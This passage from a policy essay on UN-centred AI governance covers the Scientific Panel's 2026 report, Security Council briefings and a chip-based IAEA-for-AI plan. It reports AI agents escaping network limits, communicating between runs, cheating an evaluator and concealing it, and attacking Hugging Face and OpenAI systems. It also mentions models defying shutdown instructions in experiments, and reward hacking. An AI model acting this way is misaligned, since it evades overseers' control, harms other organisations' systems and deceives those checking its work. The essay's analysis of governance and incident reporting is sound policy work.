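The resolution also requires the Panel's reports to be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" and to draw on existing research. Suppose a company is about to train a model that could do AI research without people. The Panel can summarise the evidence that such a model might be dangerous, describe how regulators handle new aircraft, and point out that nobody has a reliable way to control the model. It cannot advise governments to require a licence, and it has no right to examine the model. If an army were training the same model, the Panel could not discuss it at all, because the resolution covers only non-military AI.

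In practice, the line between evidence and advice is somewhat unclear. In its first report, the Panel called for better cooperation with the operators of critical infrastructure and described a UN-based platform for talks with AI developers as "one promising option". A strict reader could count both statements as prescriptions.

The Panel presents its annual report at the Global Dialogue, where governments, companies, researchers and campaigners discuss it along with topics such as safety, human rights and open-source AI. The co-chairs then write a summary, which does not commit governments to anything because they do not negotiate its wording. In 2027 the co-chairs will also consult governments to seek "common understandings" on priorities for international AI governance.

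### The preliminary report and the Geneva meeting

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) published its *Preliminary Report* on 1 July 2026. Its members broadly agreed with the report but did not have to endorse every point. It covers seven areas, including AI research and its economic effects, human rights, culture and child safety.

The Panel found that AI was improving faster than anyone's ability to measure or govern it. On Humanity's Last Exam, a test of 2,500 questions designed to be hard for AI, the best score rose from 8% to 45% in 16 months. The companies that build the most advanced models also largely design the safety tests for them, and government experts mainly see the results those companies choose to share. In laboratory experiments, AI systems had broken their safety instructions to avoid being shut down. The Panel concluded that there was no scientific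 guarantee that AI agents would do as they were told.

It also found that AI's effects depended heavily on how people used it. In a trial with nearly a thousand secondary school students in Türkiye, an ordinary chatbot improved students' practice results in mathematics by 48%, while a tutoring system that gave guided hints improved them by 127%. In a later test, students who had used the ordinary chatbot did worse than expected from their practice results. Evidence on jobs was also mixed. In the United States, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 had fallen by about 15%, in relative terms, in the occupations most exposed to AI, but Danish data showed almost no effect on employment, hours or wages.

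The Panel described an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act early may have to rely on weak evidence, while those that wait for strong evidence may act too late. A scientific panel does not remove this dilemma, because its own reports go out of date quickly. In July, the Panel cited a finding that the length of software tasks AI could complete was doubling every four to seven months. By November, METR estimated that it was doubling faster than that.

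Governments received the findings five days later in Geneva, where the Global Dialogue held its first full meeting on 6 and 7 July, alongside a large AI summit run by the International Telecommunication Union. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI announced when it released the report that more than 30 of its members were due to attend. Under the resolution, a Dialogue includes a session for ministers and other senior officials, a presentation by the Panel, and thematic discussions.

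The Geneva meeting therefore let governments hear the evidence and state their positions, but it could not produce binding rules. There was little time even for this. Split equally among the UN's 193 members, two eight-hour days would give each just under five minutes and leave no time for the scientists, companies and civil society groups that the Dialogue is also meant to include.

### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

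The Panel's first thematic brief, published in September 2026 as world leaders gathered in New York, was about the break-in at Hugging Face.

OpenAI had been training and testing AI agents on cybersecurity tasks. Developers train agents partly by trial and error, using a program to score each attempt. An agent can sometimes raise its score without doing the task properly, which researchers call reward hacking, or interfere with the scoring itself, which they call reward tampering. An agent can do either without wanting anything in the human sense, because training strengthens whatever behaviour scores well.

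Between May and July 2026, some of these agents got around the limits on their network access and communicated between test runs that OpenAI meant to keep separate. They cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it, and they compromised parts of both companies' systems. No person directed the individual steps, according to the Panel's summary of the brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*.

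METR's independent investigation found that about 1,200 agents had used an unauthorised message board and about 700 had joined the attack. Mowshowitz's *AI #195* (November 2026) quotes OpenAI's account of a further episode on 19 July, in which five agents built on the work of others to run commands on OpenAI's own research computers, change evaluation settings and obtain private grading code. OpenAI published two technical reports on the Hugging Face attack in late August (Kahn, *OpenAI's reports on its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face*, 2026).

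The Panel's press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), gives two readings of these events. The simpler is that OpenAI neglected basic cybersecurity. The more worrying is that current training methods can produce agents that adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety instructions and conceal it. If so, tighter security would have stopped this attack but might fail against a more capable agent that understood the security and planned around it. Bengio said researchers had long warned that a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it could together lead to a loss of control. He said these three conditions had come together in a real system rather than a laboratory.

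The Panel defines loss of control as a situation in which people "cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop" an autonomous AI system. People did stop these agents, but until then OpenAI had failed to constrain them, and arguably to direct them. This was a brief loss of control if one of the three failures is enough to meet the definition, but not if all three are necessary. The Panel did not predict a severe loss of control or estimate its probability, but it warned that stopping these agents does not show that people could stop more capable ones.

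Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, argue that the Panel should have blamed OpenAI rather than misaligned agents. Virginia Dignum had been a member of the Advisory Body that proposed the Panel. In their view, the agents did what OpenAI had built them to do, and harmful shortcuts are the logical result when a system has a fixed goal, no legitimate way to reach it and weak rules. They also object to the Panel's description of agents as accepting a "sacrifice" for the good of the group, because an agent's written reasoning is only plausible text and may not reveal any intention. They would rather hold the company liable, which governments could do without settling whether AI might cause extinction.

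Salvaggio (2026) had made a related complaint in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*. The July report's definition of AI describes systems that perceive, learn and act, but does not mention the people who design them. Salvaggio fears that governments will repeat this omission in their own policies.

These critics are right that a developer can be sued and an agent cannot, but a developer can be liable for harm that misalignment caused. It may be negligent precisely because it gave network access to a system whose behaviour it could not predict, and a court would need technical evidence about that behaviour to decide what reasonable care required. The Panel did discuss liability, but it raised the difficulty of proving causation and the problem of losses too large for one firm to pay. Liability also works mainly after harm has occurred, so it is a weak protection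 against irreversible harm.

Courts may soon test the critics' approach in a case that does not depend on any finding about the agents' goals. California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026).

The Panel's most useful point for global governance is that AI failures can cross borders, and no single company or country sees enough incidents to recognise every new pattern. In aviation, airlines and investigators report accidents and near misses so that an airline in one country can learn from a fault found in another. The Panel listed incident reporting among the practices that could be adapted for AI. The Advisory Body had proposed a modest, voluntary version two years earlier.

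### AGI on the Panel's agenda

Glenn's May 2026 briefing to the Council of Presidents includes a message that the slides attribute to Bengio. According to the message, the Scientific Panel "unfortunately" has no working group on AGI, although one group looks at misalignment and related safety issues. Most members worried more about present harms, inequality, human rights, the environment and the needs of poorer countries. Some, including ordinary academics as well as people with ties to industry, pushed back against hypothetical risks. The message predicted that the Panel's report would mention AI deception but not its plausible consequence, a loss of control.

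That prediction was wrong. The July report discusses loss of control first among the risks of AI agents, and the Panel wrote that it "grows significantly" as people give AI more freedom to act. The Panel also warned that AI increasingly helps to develop AI, which could speed up progress and produce systems too clever to control. Two months later, the Panel devoted its first brief to the subject. According to Tucker and colleagues, the brief mentions human extinction as an outcome that some experts find plausible and others dismiss.

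The Panel published its report on 1 July, and the attack on Hugging Face took place that month, so the report cannot have been a response to it. Perhaps Bengio persuaded the doubters, or perhaps he was too pessimistic about them. The message is known only from Glenn's slides, which do not show whether it is quoted in full. It is still good evidence that members disagreed, but a report that needs only broad agreement can include a risk that some members think remote.

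The message was right about AGI. The July report mentions AGI only in passing, in a list of labels people have given AI over the years. Its subjects for future briefs include child safety, the environment, space and financial markets, but not AGI. The brief on losing control was not among those subjects either, so the Panel can evidently change its plans in response to events.

How much this matters depends on what an AGI working group would do. The Panel's warnings about control apply to any sufficiently capable agent, whether or not it counts as AGI, so they avoid the dispute over definitions that makes AGI so hard to regulate. A working group that spent its first year on that dispute would probably add little. However, nobody on the Panel is specifically responsible for judging how close AI is to improving itself without people, or what governments would need to have ready by then. The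 proposed AGI Observatory would make the first of these judgments.

Glenn suggests in his slides that the Panel set up an AGI group. This would not require a special session or even a new resolution, because the General Assembly has already allowed the Panel to create working groups as it sees fit. The main obstacle is therefore that supporters on the Panel would have to persuade colleagues with other priorities.

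### Arguments for and against light institutions

Supporters of this approach can first point to its legitimacy. The G7 can agree on rules for AI, but it cannot easily explain why the rest of the world should follow them. Every government has a place in the Global Dialogue, including those of the 118 countries outside the earlier initiatives. The Panel's July report lists members from China, Iran, Israel, Russia and the United States. When such a group broadly agrees that nobody has a reliable way to control highly autonomous AI, governments will find it harder to dismiss the claim as American marketing or Western alarmism.

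Shared evidence could also help later negotiations, because states that disagree about whether a danger exists are unlikely to agree on inspections to prevent it. The UN does not review or approve the Panel's findings, which makes the Panel faster and less open to political editing than the IPCC, whose summaries for policymakers need line-by-line approval from governments. However, because no government has endorsed the Panel's findings, any government can later ignore them without contradicting itself.

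The Panel's first report came about 21 months after the UN decided to create the Panel. Most treaties take much longer, but AI still outpaced the process. At the rates in the Panel's own report, the length of software tasks that AI agents could complete would have grown by a factor of 8 to 38 in the same period. Short papers on specific events, like the one on Hugging Face, take less time and will probably be the Panel's most useful work.

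Critics can reply that the Panel has no power to demand a model, a log or an interview. It wrote about the attack using disclosures from the two companies and METR's investigation, and it could not have written about an incident that everyone involved had kept quiet. The resolution also gave it no new budget, and relying on donations may make it harder for the Panel to hire the engineers it needs.

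Other bodies have powers that the Panel does not, and they could supply some of what it lacks. Since August 2026, the EU's AI Act has allowed the European Commission to evaluate general-purpose AI models and fine their developers. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the Commission plans to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, both of which had disclosed that agents escaped from tests and hacked other systems. If the Commission shared technical findings with the Panel, countries without a regulator of their own could learn from them. The Commission has no obligation to share them, and companies would certainly ask it to protect their secrets.

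The crowded agenda is a more fundamental problem, because it results from letting every country take part. Governments worried about AGI have to share two days a year with governments worried about languages, jobs, deepfakes and electricity. Some of those other worries are urgent. The Panel's July report describes a machine translation into Tigrinya, a language with 7 to 9 million speakers in Eritrea and Ethiopia, that turned intravenous antibiotics into "intravenous insecticides". A doctor there has good reason to worry more about such errors than about a superintelligence that may never exist. If the Panel dealt only with AGI, many countries would probably stop listening to it, and it would lose its main strength, which is its legitimacy.

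The ban on military subjects is harder to defend on these grounds. Governments accepted it to reach agreement on the rest, but it keeps the only standing UN body for assessing AI from assessing military uses, where states have the strongest reasons to hurry. The Millennium Project's licensing plan has the same gap.

The Panel seems to consider the present arrangements inadequate. In July it wrote that discussions among developers, governments and scientists were partial and ad hoc, and that a UN platform could host them continuously. The Global Dialogue next meets in New York in May 2027, according to Mila, the AI institute that Bengio founded. The General Assembly may reconsider the terms of both bodies in its session beginning in September 2027, when it reviews the Global Digital Compact. Governments could use that review to add incident reporting to the Dialogue or to promise the Panel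 access to test results, though only governments with AI companies on their territory could provide that access.

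## What briefings to UN bodies can do

Arranging a briefing is much easier than creating an institution, because nobody has to negotiate a text, find money or change a law. Someone with relevant knowledge speaks to an official audience, usually for a few minutes. People who want stronger governance of AI have briefed both the retired officials of the Council of Presidents and the fifteen governments on the Security Council.

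### How the two kinds of briefing work

| | Council of Presidents | Security Council |
|---|---|---|
| Who arranges it | The former presidents invite a speaker | Usually the country holding the presidency that month |
| Who speaks | The invited expert | Invited briefers, the fifteen members and sometimes other states |
| Record | None required, though Glenn's slides are public | An official word-for-word record |
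| Possible result | Letters, declarations and introductions | A joint statement or a binding resolution |

The Security Council's presidency rotates monthly and carries little formal power, but the president can devote a large meeting to a chosen subject. South Korea made AI the main event of its presidency in September 2025, according to Security Council Report's *September 2025 Monthly Forecast* (2025), and circulated a concept paper a few days beforehand. The Council can invite other UN members under Rule 37 and experts under Rule 39. If a member objects to the subject, the Council holds a procedural vote. Approval takes nine votes and no member has a veto, so the United States could not have blocked a meeting on AI by itself.

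A Security Council meeting is much easier to get than a joint statement, which needs the agreement of all fifteen members, or a resolution, which any permanent member can veto. In January 2000 the United States used its presidency to hold a meeting on AIDS in Africa, the Council's first on a health problem, and six months later the Council adopted a resolution on HIV among peacekeepers. Britain convened the first meeting on climate change in 2007, but the Council did not vote on a resolution on climate and security until December 2021, when twelve members supported it and Russia vetoed it. The AIDS resolution had the support of a permanent member and dealt largely with the UN's own troops. An AI resolution would probably need to be similarly narrow, and it would certainly need American and Chinese consent.

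### Glenn's presentation in May 2026

Glenn briefly reviewed AGI for the former presidents in 14 slides. The slides covered American companies' investment in AI, the dangers described in the 2025 panel report, and seven reasons why new technology might destroy more jobs this time than in the past. They rely heavily on short quotations from well-known executives, presumably because Glenn had to persuade people without technical training that the matter was urgent.

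Glenn told the Council that half of AI researchers surveyed saw at least a 10% chance of human extinction because people could not control AI. This was one of the most alarming figures in the briefing, but it was weaker than it looked. It seems to come from a 2022 survey by the research group AI Impacts. Fewer than 200 people answered that question, which also covered a permanent and severe loss of human power short of extinction. A hostile ambassador might have pointed this out in the Security Council, but an informal briefing has no opposing side, so the audience depends more on the speaker to be careful.

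Glenn's three stages of AGI also suggest that a government relying on the test for shutting a system down could act too late. A system meets the test only when it can improve itself and satisfies three other conditions, but by then it would be at least a mid AGI, which might already be impossible to turn off. The government would do better to treat each condition as a separate warning, for example by requiring companies to notify a regulator as soon as an AI obtains money or computing power without permission.

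Glenn ended with actions for discussion, including more letters from the Club of Rome and an AGI working group on the Scientific Panel. The other four would need governments or parliaments to act:

- Member states would request a special session of the General Assembly on AGI.
- Governments would take up a draft UN treaty on AI and AGI. José Jaime Villalobos, a member of the 2025 panel, leads the work on it at the Future of Life Institute.
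- A UN resolution would establish a "Committee of the Willing" to study the feasibility of an agency.
- The Inter-Parliamentary Union (IPU), an organisation of more than 180 national parliaments, would form a committee with AGI experts to write a generic law on licensing AGI.

A draft treaty written outside government can give supporters something concrete to argue over. In 1997 Costa Rica circulated a model convention against nuclear weapons that lawyers, scientists and campaigners had written. Twenty years later, governments adopted a treaty banning the weapons, but no nuclear-armed state has joined it. A draft AGI treaty could easily end the same way, signed by many countries but not by any that build the technology.

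The feasibility study is easier because willing governments could pay for one without a resolution, although a resolution would give it the UN's name and probably some help from UN staff. Glenn limits the committee to willing governments, which avoids having to persuade the US government first. The study would still have to cover what an agency could do without the United States.

The model law is the most original idea on the list. The IPU cannot legislate, but its members can take a text home and adapt it. More than 80 countries have passed legislation based on or influenced by the UN's 1996 model law on electronic commerce. A small country with few AI specialists could save years by starting from a competent draft, and it would not have to wait for a treaty. However, the US Congress, the legislature that matters most, is not a member of the IPU, so the proposal has no direct route into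 it. The drafters would also face the familiar problem of defining AGI.

There is no public evidence that any government or parliament has adopted these four ideas because of the briefing. Half a year is a short time at the UN, and former presidents work largely through private conversations, so some influence could remain hidden. But an invitation to give another briefing is not enough to show that this one mattered.

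### From general risks to loss of control

Britain convened the Security Council's first formal meeting on AI in July 2023. The speakers mostly surveyed AI's uses, such as peacekeeping and development, and its risks, such as disinformation, cyberattacks and autonomous weapons. Loss of control was already a minor theme. China warned that AI should not become a "runaway horse" (Zhang, 2026, *China's AI firms DeepSeek, Moonshot invited to attend UN Security Council meeting*), and the Chinese researcher Zeng Yi raised the possibility of human extinction.

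The United States convened the second meeting in December 2024. Digital Watch's *Artificial intelligence (AI)* summarises it mainly as a discussion of cooperation, inclusive governance and the gap between countries with and without access to AI. One of the briefers was Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist and a prominent sceptic about AI escaping human control. The country holding the presidency has a large say over who speaks, and therefore over which dangers the members hear about.

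The third meeting, held under South Korea's presidency in September 2025, lasted about three hours. The United Nations' *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (2025), an automatic transcript rather than an official record, includes Secretary-General António Guterres's four priorities: human control over the use of force, coherent regulation, protection against false information in conflicts, and help for countries with little AI capacity. None of these was specifically about a civilian AI system escaping its operators.

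At the 2025 meeting, Yoshua Bengio listed loss of control as the third risk from AI, after concentrated power and malicious use. He thought AI might surpass most people at most cognitive tasks within five to ten years, and asked governments to prepare for an irreversible loss of control even if the probability was small. The next speaker, Yejin Choi of Stanford University, talked about making AI smaller, cheaper and better at languages other than English.

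France devoted the fourth meeting, on 23 September 2026, to the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. It was the Council's first meeting specifically on that subject. Bengio described agents that had escaped their containment, attacked other systems and hidden their cheating, and told the members, "The dangers are real and imminent". This was a considerable change from one year earlier, when he had described the probability as possibly small.

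### What the briefers asked for

Four people briefed the Council in 2026. Bengio spoke first, followed by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face joined by video. The table draws mainly on Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026).

| Briefer | Main requests |
|---|---|
| Bengio | Licences for frontier AI; a common definition of AI incidents and shared reporting; agreements to promote AI that is safe by design |
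| Altman | Common standards for measuring capabilities and risks; fast incident reporting; secure channels for sharing threats and vulnerabilities |
| Amodei | A ban on using AI to develop biological weapons; ways to verify commitments; common safety tests; notice of incidents that affect global security |
| Delangue | Stronger standards for disclosing incidents; mandatory sharing of full agent traces, the records of what an agent did; more open-source AI |

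All four wanted better incident reporting. Their agreement is some evidence in its favor because they had different reasons for wanting it, since one led the company whose agents had attacked Hugging Face and another led Hugging Face. Reporting is also a modest enough measure for governments that disagree about nearly everything else to accept. It would not prevent a first accident, but it might keep a second company from repeating it.

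Bengio and Altman differed on licensing. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Yoshua Bengio urges UN Security Council to license frontier AI like nuclear power*, Bengio wanted governments to license frontier AI as they license nuclear power. Altman said companies should not build a system without strong evidence that they could align it, monitor it and keep it safe, but this leaves open who would judge the evidence. His standard would amount to licensing if a regulator judged it, but would only be a promise if OpenAI did.

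Amodei's ban looks like the easiest proposal to turn into a Council resolution, because it is narrow and hardly any government would defend a right to make biological weapons. But the Biological Weapons Convention already forbids its members to develop such weapons by any means, and Resolution 1540 requires every state to outlaw them for terrorists. A new resolution would therefore add most if it required governments to make developers test whether their models can help make these weapons, and block that ability.

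Judging by the four briefers in Xinhua's account, the Council heard from three American companies and no Chinese ones. Reuters had reported that representatives of the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot were also expected to brief the meeting.

### France, China and the United States

France had to explain why the UN Security Council, which is responsible for peace, should discuss commercial software. According to the Center on International Cooperation, France argued that AI gives more people access to expertise useful for cyber, biological and chemical attacks. Liberia's ambassador went further and said that any technology affecting war, sovereignty and geopolitical stability belonged on the Council's agenda.

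French foreign minister Jean-Noël Barrot said that AI's capabilities should not grow faster than people's ability to understand, evaluate and control it. He wanted countries to write rules together within the UN and set up a global governance mechanism, according to *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (尚 and 谭, 2026), a report for China's Xinhua news agency. Taken literally, his first statement would require developers to slow down whenever safety research fell behind, which would probably mean slowing down now.

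China also supported international governance, but for partly different reasons. The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026) reports that China's ambassador, Fu Cong, warned against great powers using AI for "digital hegemony" and called the technology "a shared asset for all humanity". China wanted more cooperation on open-source AI and public oversight of technology companies. These positions suit a country whose best models are open and somewhat behind the American ones. But open-source AI and public oversight are hard to combine, because once a company has published a model, nobody can recall every copy or make every user keep an off switch.

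The United States rejected international controls. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said that dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" and that rapid progress was no reason to pause. Russia took a middle position. Its representative wanted human control over AI, but wanted each state to decide on its own controls.

### The American case, and the replies to it

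The speed of AI progress is a good argument for the American position. At the pace METR now reports, the length of the tasks AI can complete would grow about a thousandfold in three years. A treaty that took three years to negotiate might therefore set a threshold that was already useless and still delay new medicines or other valuable products.

Treaties can deal with this by leaving the numbers to a later process. Under the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, members can tighten the limits on chemicals they already control without ratifying a new treaty. If they cannot reach consensus, a qualified majority can bind the rest. Members of an AI treaty could update its tests in the same way. But a government could then be bound by a limit it had voted against, which is close to the drift that Kratsios warned about. Requiring every member's consent to each change would protect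 sovereignty, but the treaty would probably fall behind the technology.

Americans can also say that their voters can remove a president who regulates AI badly, but not a UN official. This is a serious objection to giving an international agency broad powers. But people outside the United States have no vote on how American companies test their products. Australians, whose government's systems an OpenAI agent had entered, can fairly reply that their sovereignty is at stake too.

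The fear of centralised control is stronger still. A body with the power to stop AI development could fall under the influence of governments that want to censor their citizens or hold back a rival, and one bad decision would apply everywhere. This is a strong objection to a world agency that licenses every model, but a much weaker one to incident reports and common tests, which were the requests the 2026 briefers had most in common and which leave decisions with national governments.

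Those small measures could still lead to larger ones. A common test might become a market requirement, and a company might follow it abroad regardless of the US government's position. But a series of meetings cannot legally impose an agency on the United States.

The American government's conduct also complicates its case, since it evidently accepts some state control over frontier AI when it exercises that control itself. Chronicle.lu's *AI Leaders Warn UN of Security Risks as Systems Grow More Powerful* (2026) reports that President Trump has argued that the United States does not need new rules specific to AI. Yet in June 2026 his administration stopped foreign nationals from using Anthropic's newest and most powerful models. At that month's G7 summit, Emmanuel Macron was glad that American officials saw a danger but called the response "strictly nationalist", SecurityWeek reported.

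### Company heads as witnesses

A familiar objection to the 2026 meeting is that company heads were advising governments on how to regulate their companies. Altman's company, OpenAI, had caused the incident under discussion. Detailed international standards could favour OpenAI and Anthropic, which can afford large compliance departments, over smaller competitors. Delangue asked for more open-source AI, which his company, Hugging Face, distributes. Bengio runs no AI company, but one of his proposals was connected to LawZero, the nonprofit he founded to develop AI that is safe by design.

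The Council could hardly have left out the companies, which know things about their models that ambassadors cannot learn elsewhere. Some of what their executives said went against their commercial interests. Amodei promised that Anthropic would slow down as needed to make each new release safe. Altman said the industry could not refuse to slow down merely because the benefits were so large, according to Newtalk's *Anthropic執行長：為確保AI安全 必要時將放慢腳步* (2026). He also told the Council that laboratories in San Francisco could not make the most important decisions alone.

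Briefers risk little by making such statements, however, because they do not speak under oath and the Council did not require documents from them. Altman's record is also a reason for caution. In May 2023 he proposed to the US Senate an agency that would license powerful AI. Two years later he told a Senate committee that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous. Governments should therefore give more weight to the laws that companies support or oppose at home than to what their leaders tell the UN.

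Bengio responded to the related suspicion that warnings about AI are a form of marketing by saying that independent experts had confirmed the agents' behaviour. He also rejected the companies' claim that competition prevents them from slowing down. *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes him as saying, "They've told us they would slow down if they could. They can". Any one company can slow down, but his criticism is somewhat unfair because a company that does so alone may lose its place to a less careful one. The Council would have learned more if it had also heard from METR, whose staff investigated the Hugging Face attack, and from a lawyer or campaigner who thinks the companies should be liable for the damage.

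### What briefings have changed

The best-known evidence of growing attention comes from the General Debate, the Assembly's annual series of speeches by national leaders. Five delegations mentioned AI in 2022, and 128 of 194 did in 2026. The Assembly's president, Khalilur Rahman, said that more delegations raised AI than climate change or human rights, according to another Xinhua report, *第81届联合国大会一般性辩论闭幕* (尚, 2026). In the UN News account carried by allAfrica (2026), however, the word that stood out most was "peace".

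The count measures attention to AI, not agreement about it. A leader who wanted help buying computers for schools counts the same as one who wanted a ban on superintelligence, and Trump's speech against a "globalist scheme" to control AI presumably counts too. Starting the comparison in 2022 also exaggerates the effect of anything the UN did. That year's debate ended two months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and most politicians first used a chatbot during the period being compared.

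Briefings cannot explain much of this increase. The debate opened on 22 September 2026, a day before the Security Council met, and many leaders had probably spoken before Altman did. The Stimson Center's *AI on the Agenda* notes that a large number of leaders had already mentioned AI and technology governance the year before. Euronews' *Leaders push for stronger AI safeguards at UN* (2026) attributes the alarm in 2026 to incidents in which AI escaped human control and to warnings from company insiders.

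A better comparison is between Bengio's two briefings to the Council, in September 2025 and September 2026. He warned of loss of control both times, but the first warning was one theme in a broad debate, while the second opened a meeting devoted to the subject. Between the two, OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, and Anthropic had disclosed four cases in which its models reached outside systems during tests. The first briefing was clearly not enough to change the Council's focus by itself. The incidents were probably the main reason it changed, although AI had also become more capable and a different country held the presidency.

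Briefings seem not to have changed the American position, which is a harder test of their influence. The 2024 presidential election changed American policy at the UN far more than any expert did. In 2024 the Biden administration sponsored a General Assembly resolution on safe AI and convened the Council's second AI meeting. In September 2025, with Trump back in office, Kratsios told the Council that the United States rejected centralised control and global governance of AI. He repeated this in 2026, after the incidents.

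Briefings may still have affected how governments understood the incidents. A diplomat who heard Bengio in 2025 might have found it easier to see the Hugging Face attack as a case of AI acting against its instructions, and not just as poor security at one company, but nobody has measured this effect. Researchers could look for it by interviewing the diplomats who wrote the speeches, or by tracing unusual proposals from a briefing to an official text. Calls for human control would be weak evidence because they also come from many other sources. If the IPU produced a model law for licensing AGI, Glenn's briefing would be a much more likely source.

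The clearest result of the 2026 meeting is its public record, which includes Amodei's promise to the Security Council to slow down when necessary and Altman's standard for building new systems. These statements do not bind either company, but a regulator, journalist or court can quote them the next time one of the companies releases a model it cannot show to be safe.

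## An international agency and a chip treaty on the nuclear model

Nobody at the Security Council could check whether the companies would keep the promises they made there. Supporters of an "IAEA for AI" want an international agency that could check compliance by sending inspectors to data centres, much as the IAEA sends them to nuclear sites. Haydn Belfield, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, has developed the idea in the most detail. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) combines the agency with three other institutions, because inspectors alone would have few rules to check and no penalty to threaten. He finished the paper in September 2024 and posted it online in July 2025.

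### Four institutions built on chips

Belfield assumes that the most capable models will keep needing huge numbers of specialised chips. If so, governments can focus on the five to ten companies able to afford them. He expected that by 2030 the largest training run could use about 10,000 times as much compute as GPT-4 and as much electricity as the largest nuclear power plants produce. He concedes that the plan would be much less attractive if better algorithms, or training spread over many sites, made it unnecessary to gather so many chips in one place.

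The four institutions are:

1. **Domestic regulation.** Each country requires developers to report training runs above a threshold, then about 10^26 operations. Developers also assess the risks beforehand, protect the model from theft and submit it to independent tests. In time a regulator could refuse permission for a run or a release.
2. **An International AI Agency.** The agency turns national rules into common standards, checks that countries and companies follow them, and helps members benefit from AI.
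3. **A Secure Chips Agreement.** Members sell large quantities of the most advanced chips only to countries that comply with the agency's standards. The model is the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), whose members may export nuclear material only under IAEA safeguards.
4. **An allied partnership.** The United States, its allies and leading companies jointly build the largest computing clusters and train frontier models on them.

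Whether the rules apply depends on compute, because regulators often learn what a model can do only after its developer has trained it. The UN agency in the Millennium Project's licensing plan would mainly judge national procedures, as ICAO does. Belfield's agency would also look at individual companies and data centres.

The institutions depend on one another. Without domestic rules, the agency would have nothing to enforce inside a country, and its penalty, a refusal to sell chips, depends on the chip agreement. Chip exporters need the agency because they would otherwise have to judge their own customers, and a refusal to sell would look like ordinary trade policy. The partnership depends less on the other three, and governments could set them up without it.

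| Power | Who would hold it | What a non-member would lose |
|---|---|---|
| Approve or halt a training run | The national regulator | Nothing directly, but its developers could not show that they met the standard |
| Set standards and inspect data centres | The International AI Agency | A say in the standards, and help with skills and computing |
| Decide who can buy advanced chips | The governments of chip-producing countries | New generations of chips, and so its place at the frontier |
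| Train the largest models | The partnership, with the US government as main decision-maker | Early access to the models, and influence over their use |

The American government would be powerful in every row because it has authority over most of the leading developers, it already controls exports of advanced chips, and the partnership's clusters would be on its territory. Other countries in the chip supply chain would have some leverage too. The Netherlands makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and Taiwan makes most of those chips.

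Domestic regulation has weakened in the United States, where it matters most. When Belfield wrote, an executive order required developers to report their largest training runs, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

### One training run from start to finish

Suppose Brazil has joined the system and a Brazilian company wants to train a model using 10^27 operations, ten times the reporting threshold. The company has 300,000 advanced chips, and each does about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. Together they would finish the training in about 96 days.

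The authorities would know about the chips before they reached Brazil, because the manufacturer would give each one an identity number and every company that sold or installed it would report the transfer to a registry. If any went missing, the last recorded holder would be responsible. Belfield thinks the registry could start with reports from only six companies: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta.

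Auditors can check a random sample of the chips. If 1% of the 300,000 were missing, a sample of 300 would reveal at least one missing chip about 95% of the time, since 1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 0.95. If only 100 were missing, the chance would fall below 10%. Such a small theft matters less, however, because 100 chips would need nearly 800 years to complete the run.

The company then declares the run to Brazil's regulator and submits evidence that it is acceptably safe, much as the operator of a nuclear plant does. Once training starts, the agency can monitor it remotely. Under one proposal, auditors send coded challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip that is busy with something else responds late, so the auditors can tell that it is in use but not what it is being used for.

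Suppose these checks show the cluster working at full capacity for 150 days. The 54 undeclared days are enough for another 5.6 × 10^26 operations, well above the threshold. The company may have an innocent explanation, because the same chips can also run an existing model for customers. If inspectors instead find a second, secret model, Brazil's regulator can halt the work and punish the company, and Brazil remains in good standing.

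If Brazil refuses to act, the agency reports that the country is not complying. Belfield does not say who would make that finding or by what vote. At the IAEA, a board of 35 governments makes it and can refer the case to the Security Council, where a permanent member can veto any sanctions. The chip agreement would avoid the veto, because exporting countries could stop selling chips.

Brazil's 300,000 chips and the secret model would still work, however. Belfield relies on advanced chips going out of date too quickly to stockpile, so a country without new ones falls behind. This penalty is powerful over several years, but it would come too late if the secret model were immediately dangerous. Chips that exporters could switch off remotely would solve that problem, but few countries would want a foreign government to have such a switch.

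### How far the nuclear comparison holds

Politicians still use the nuclear comparison. A candidate for UN Secretary-General did so in September 2026, according to AFP's *Candidate for UN chief calls for AI regulation akin to nuclear weapons* (2026). Scholars use it too, and Hatz's *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons from it. Many of these works stress how different the two technologies are. Hatz argues that the comparison is still useful, partly because a nuclear policy that would fail for AI also offers a lesson. Belfield goes further and borrows the nuclear institutions themselves.

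The nuclear comparison works best on the scarcity of suppliers. Between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide make each of the dual-use goods on the nuclear exporters' control list, while one to three companies control many steps in making an advanced chip. But a chip corresponds to the equipment that enriches uranium, not to the bomb. Unlike enriched uranium, a trained model can be copied by a thief, and running it takes far fewer chips than training it did. Chip controls can therefore make it hard to create a frontier model but do little about one that has leaked.

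Nuclear activity leaves more physical evidence for inspectors than AI training does. In 2025 the IAEA carried out nearly 3,000 field verifications, maintained nearly 1,400 cameras and checked more than 24,000 seals, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026). Nuclear material is radioactive, and enrichment leaves traces that a laboratory can detect on a cotton swab. Chips emit nothing as distinctive. A large data centre is visible from space and uses a lot of electricity, but from outside, training a model is hard to distinguish from simulating the climate.

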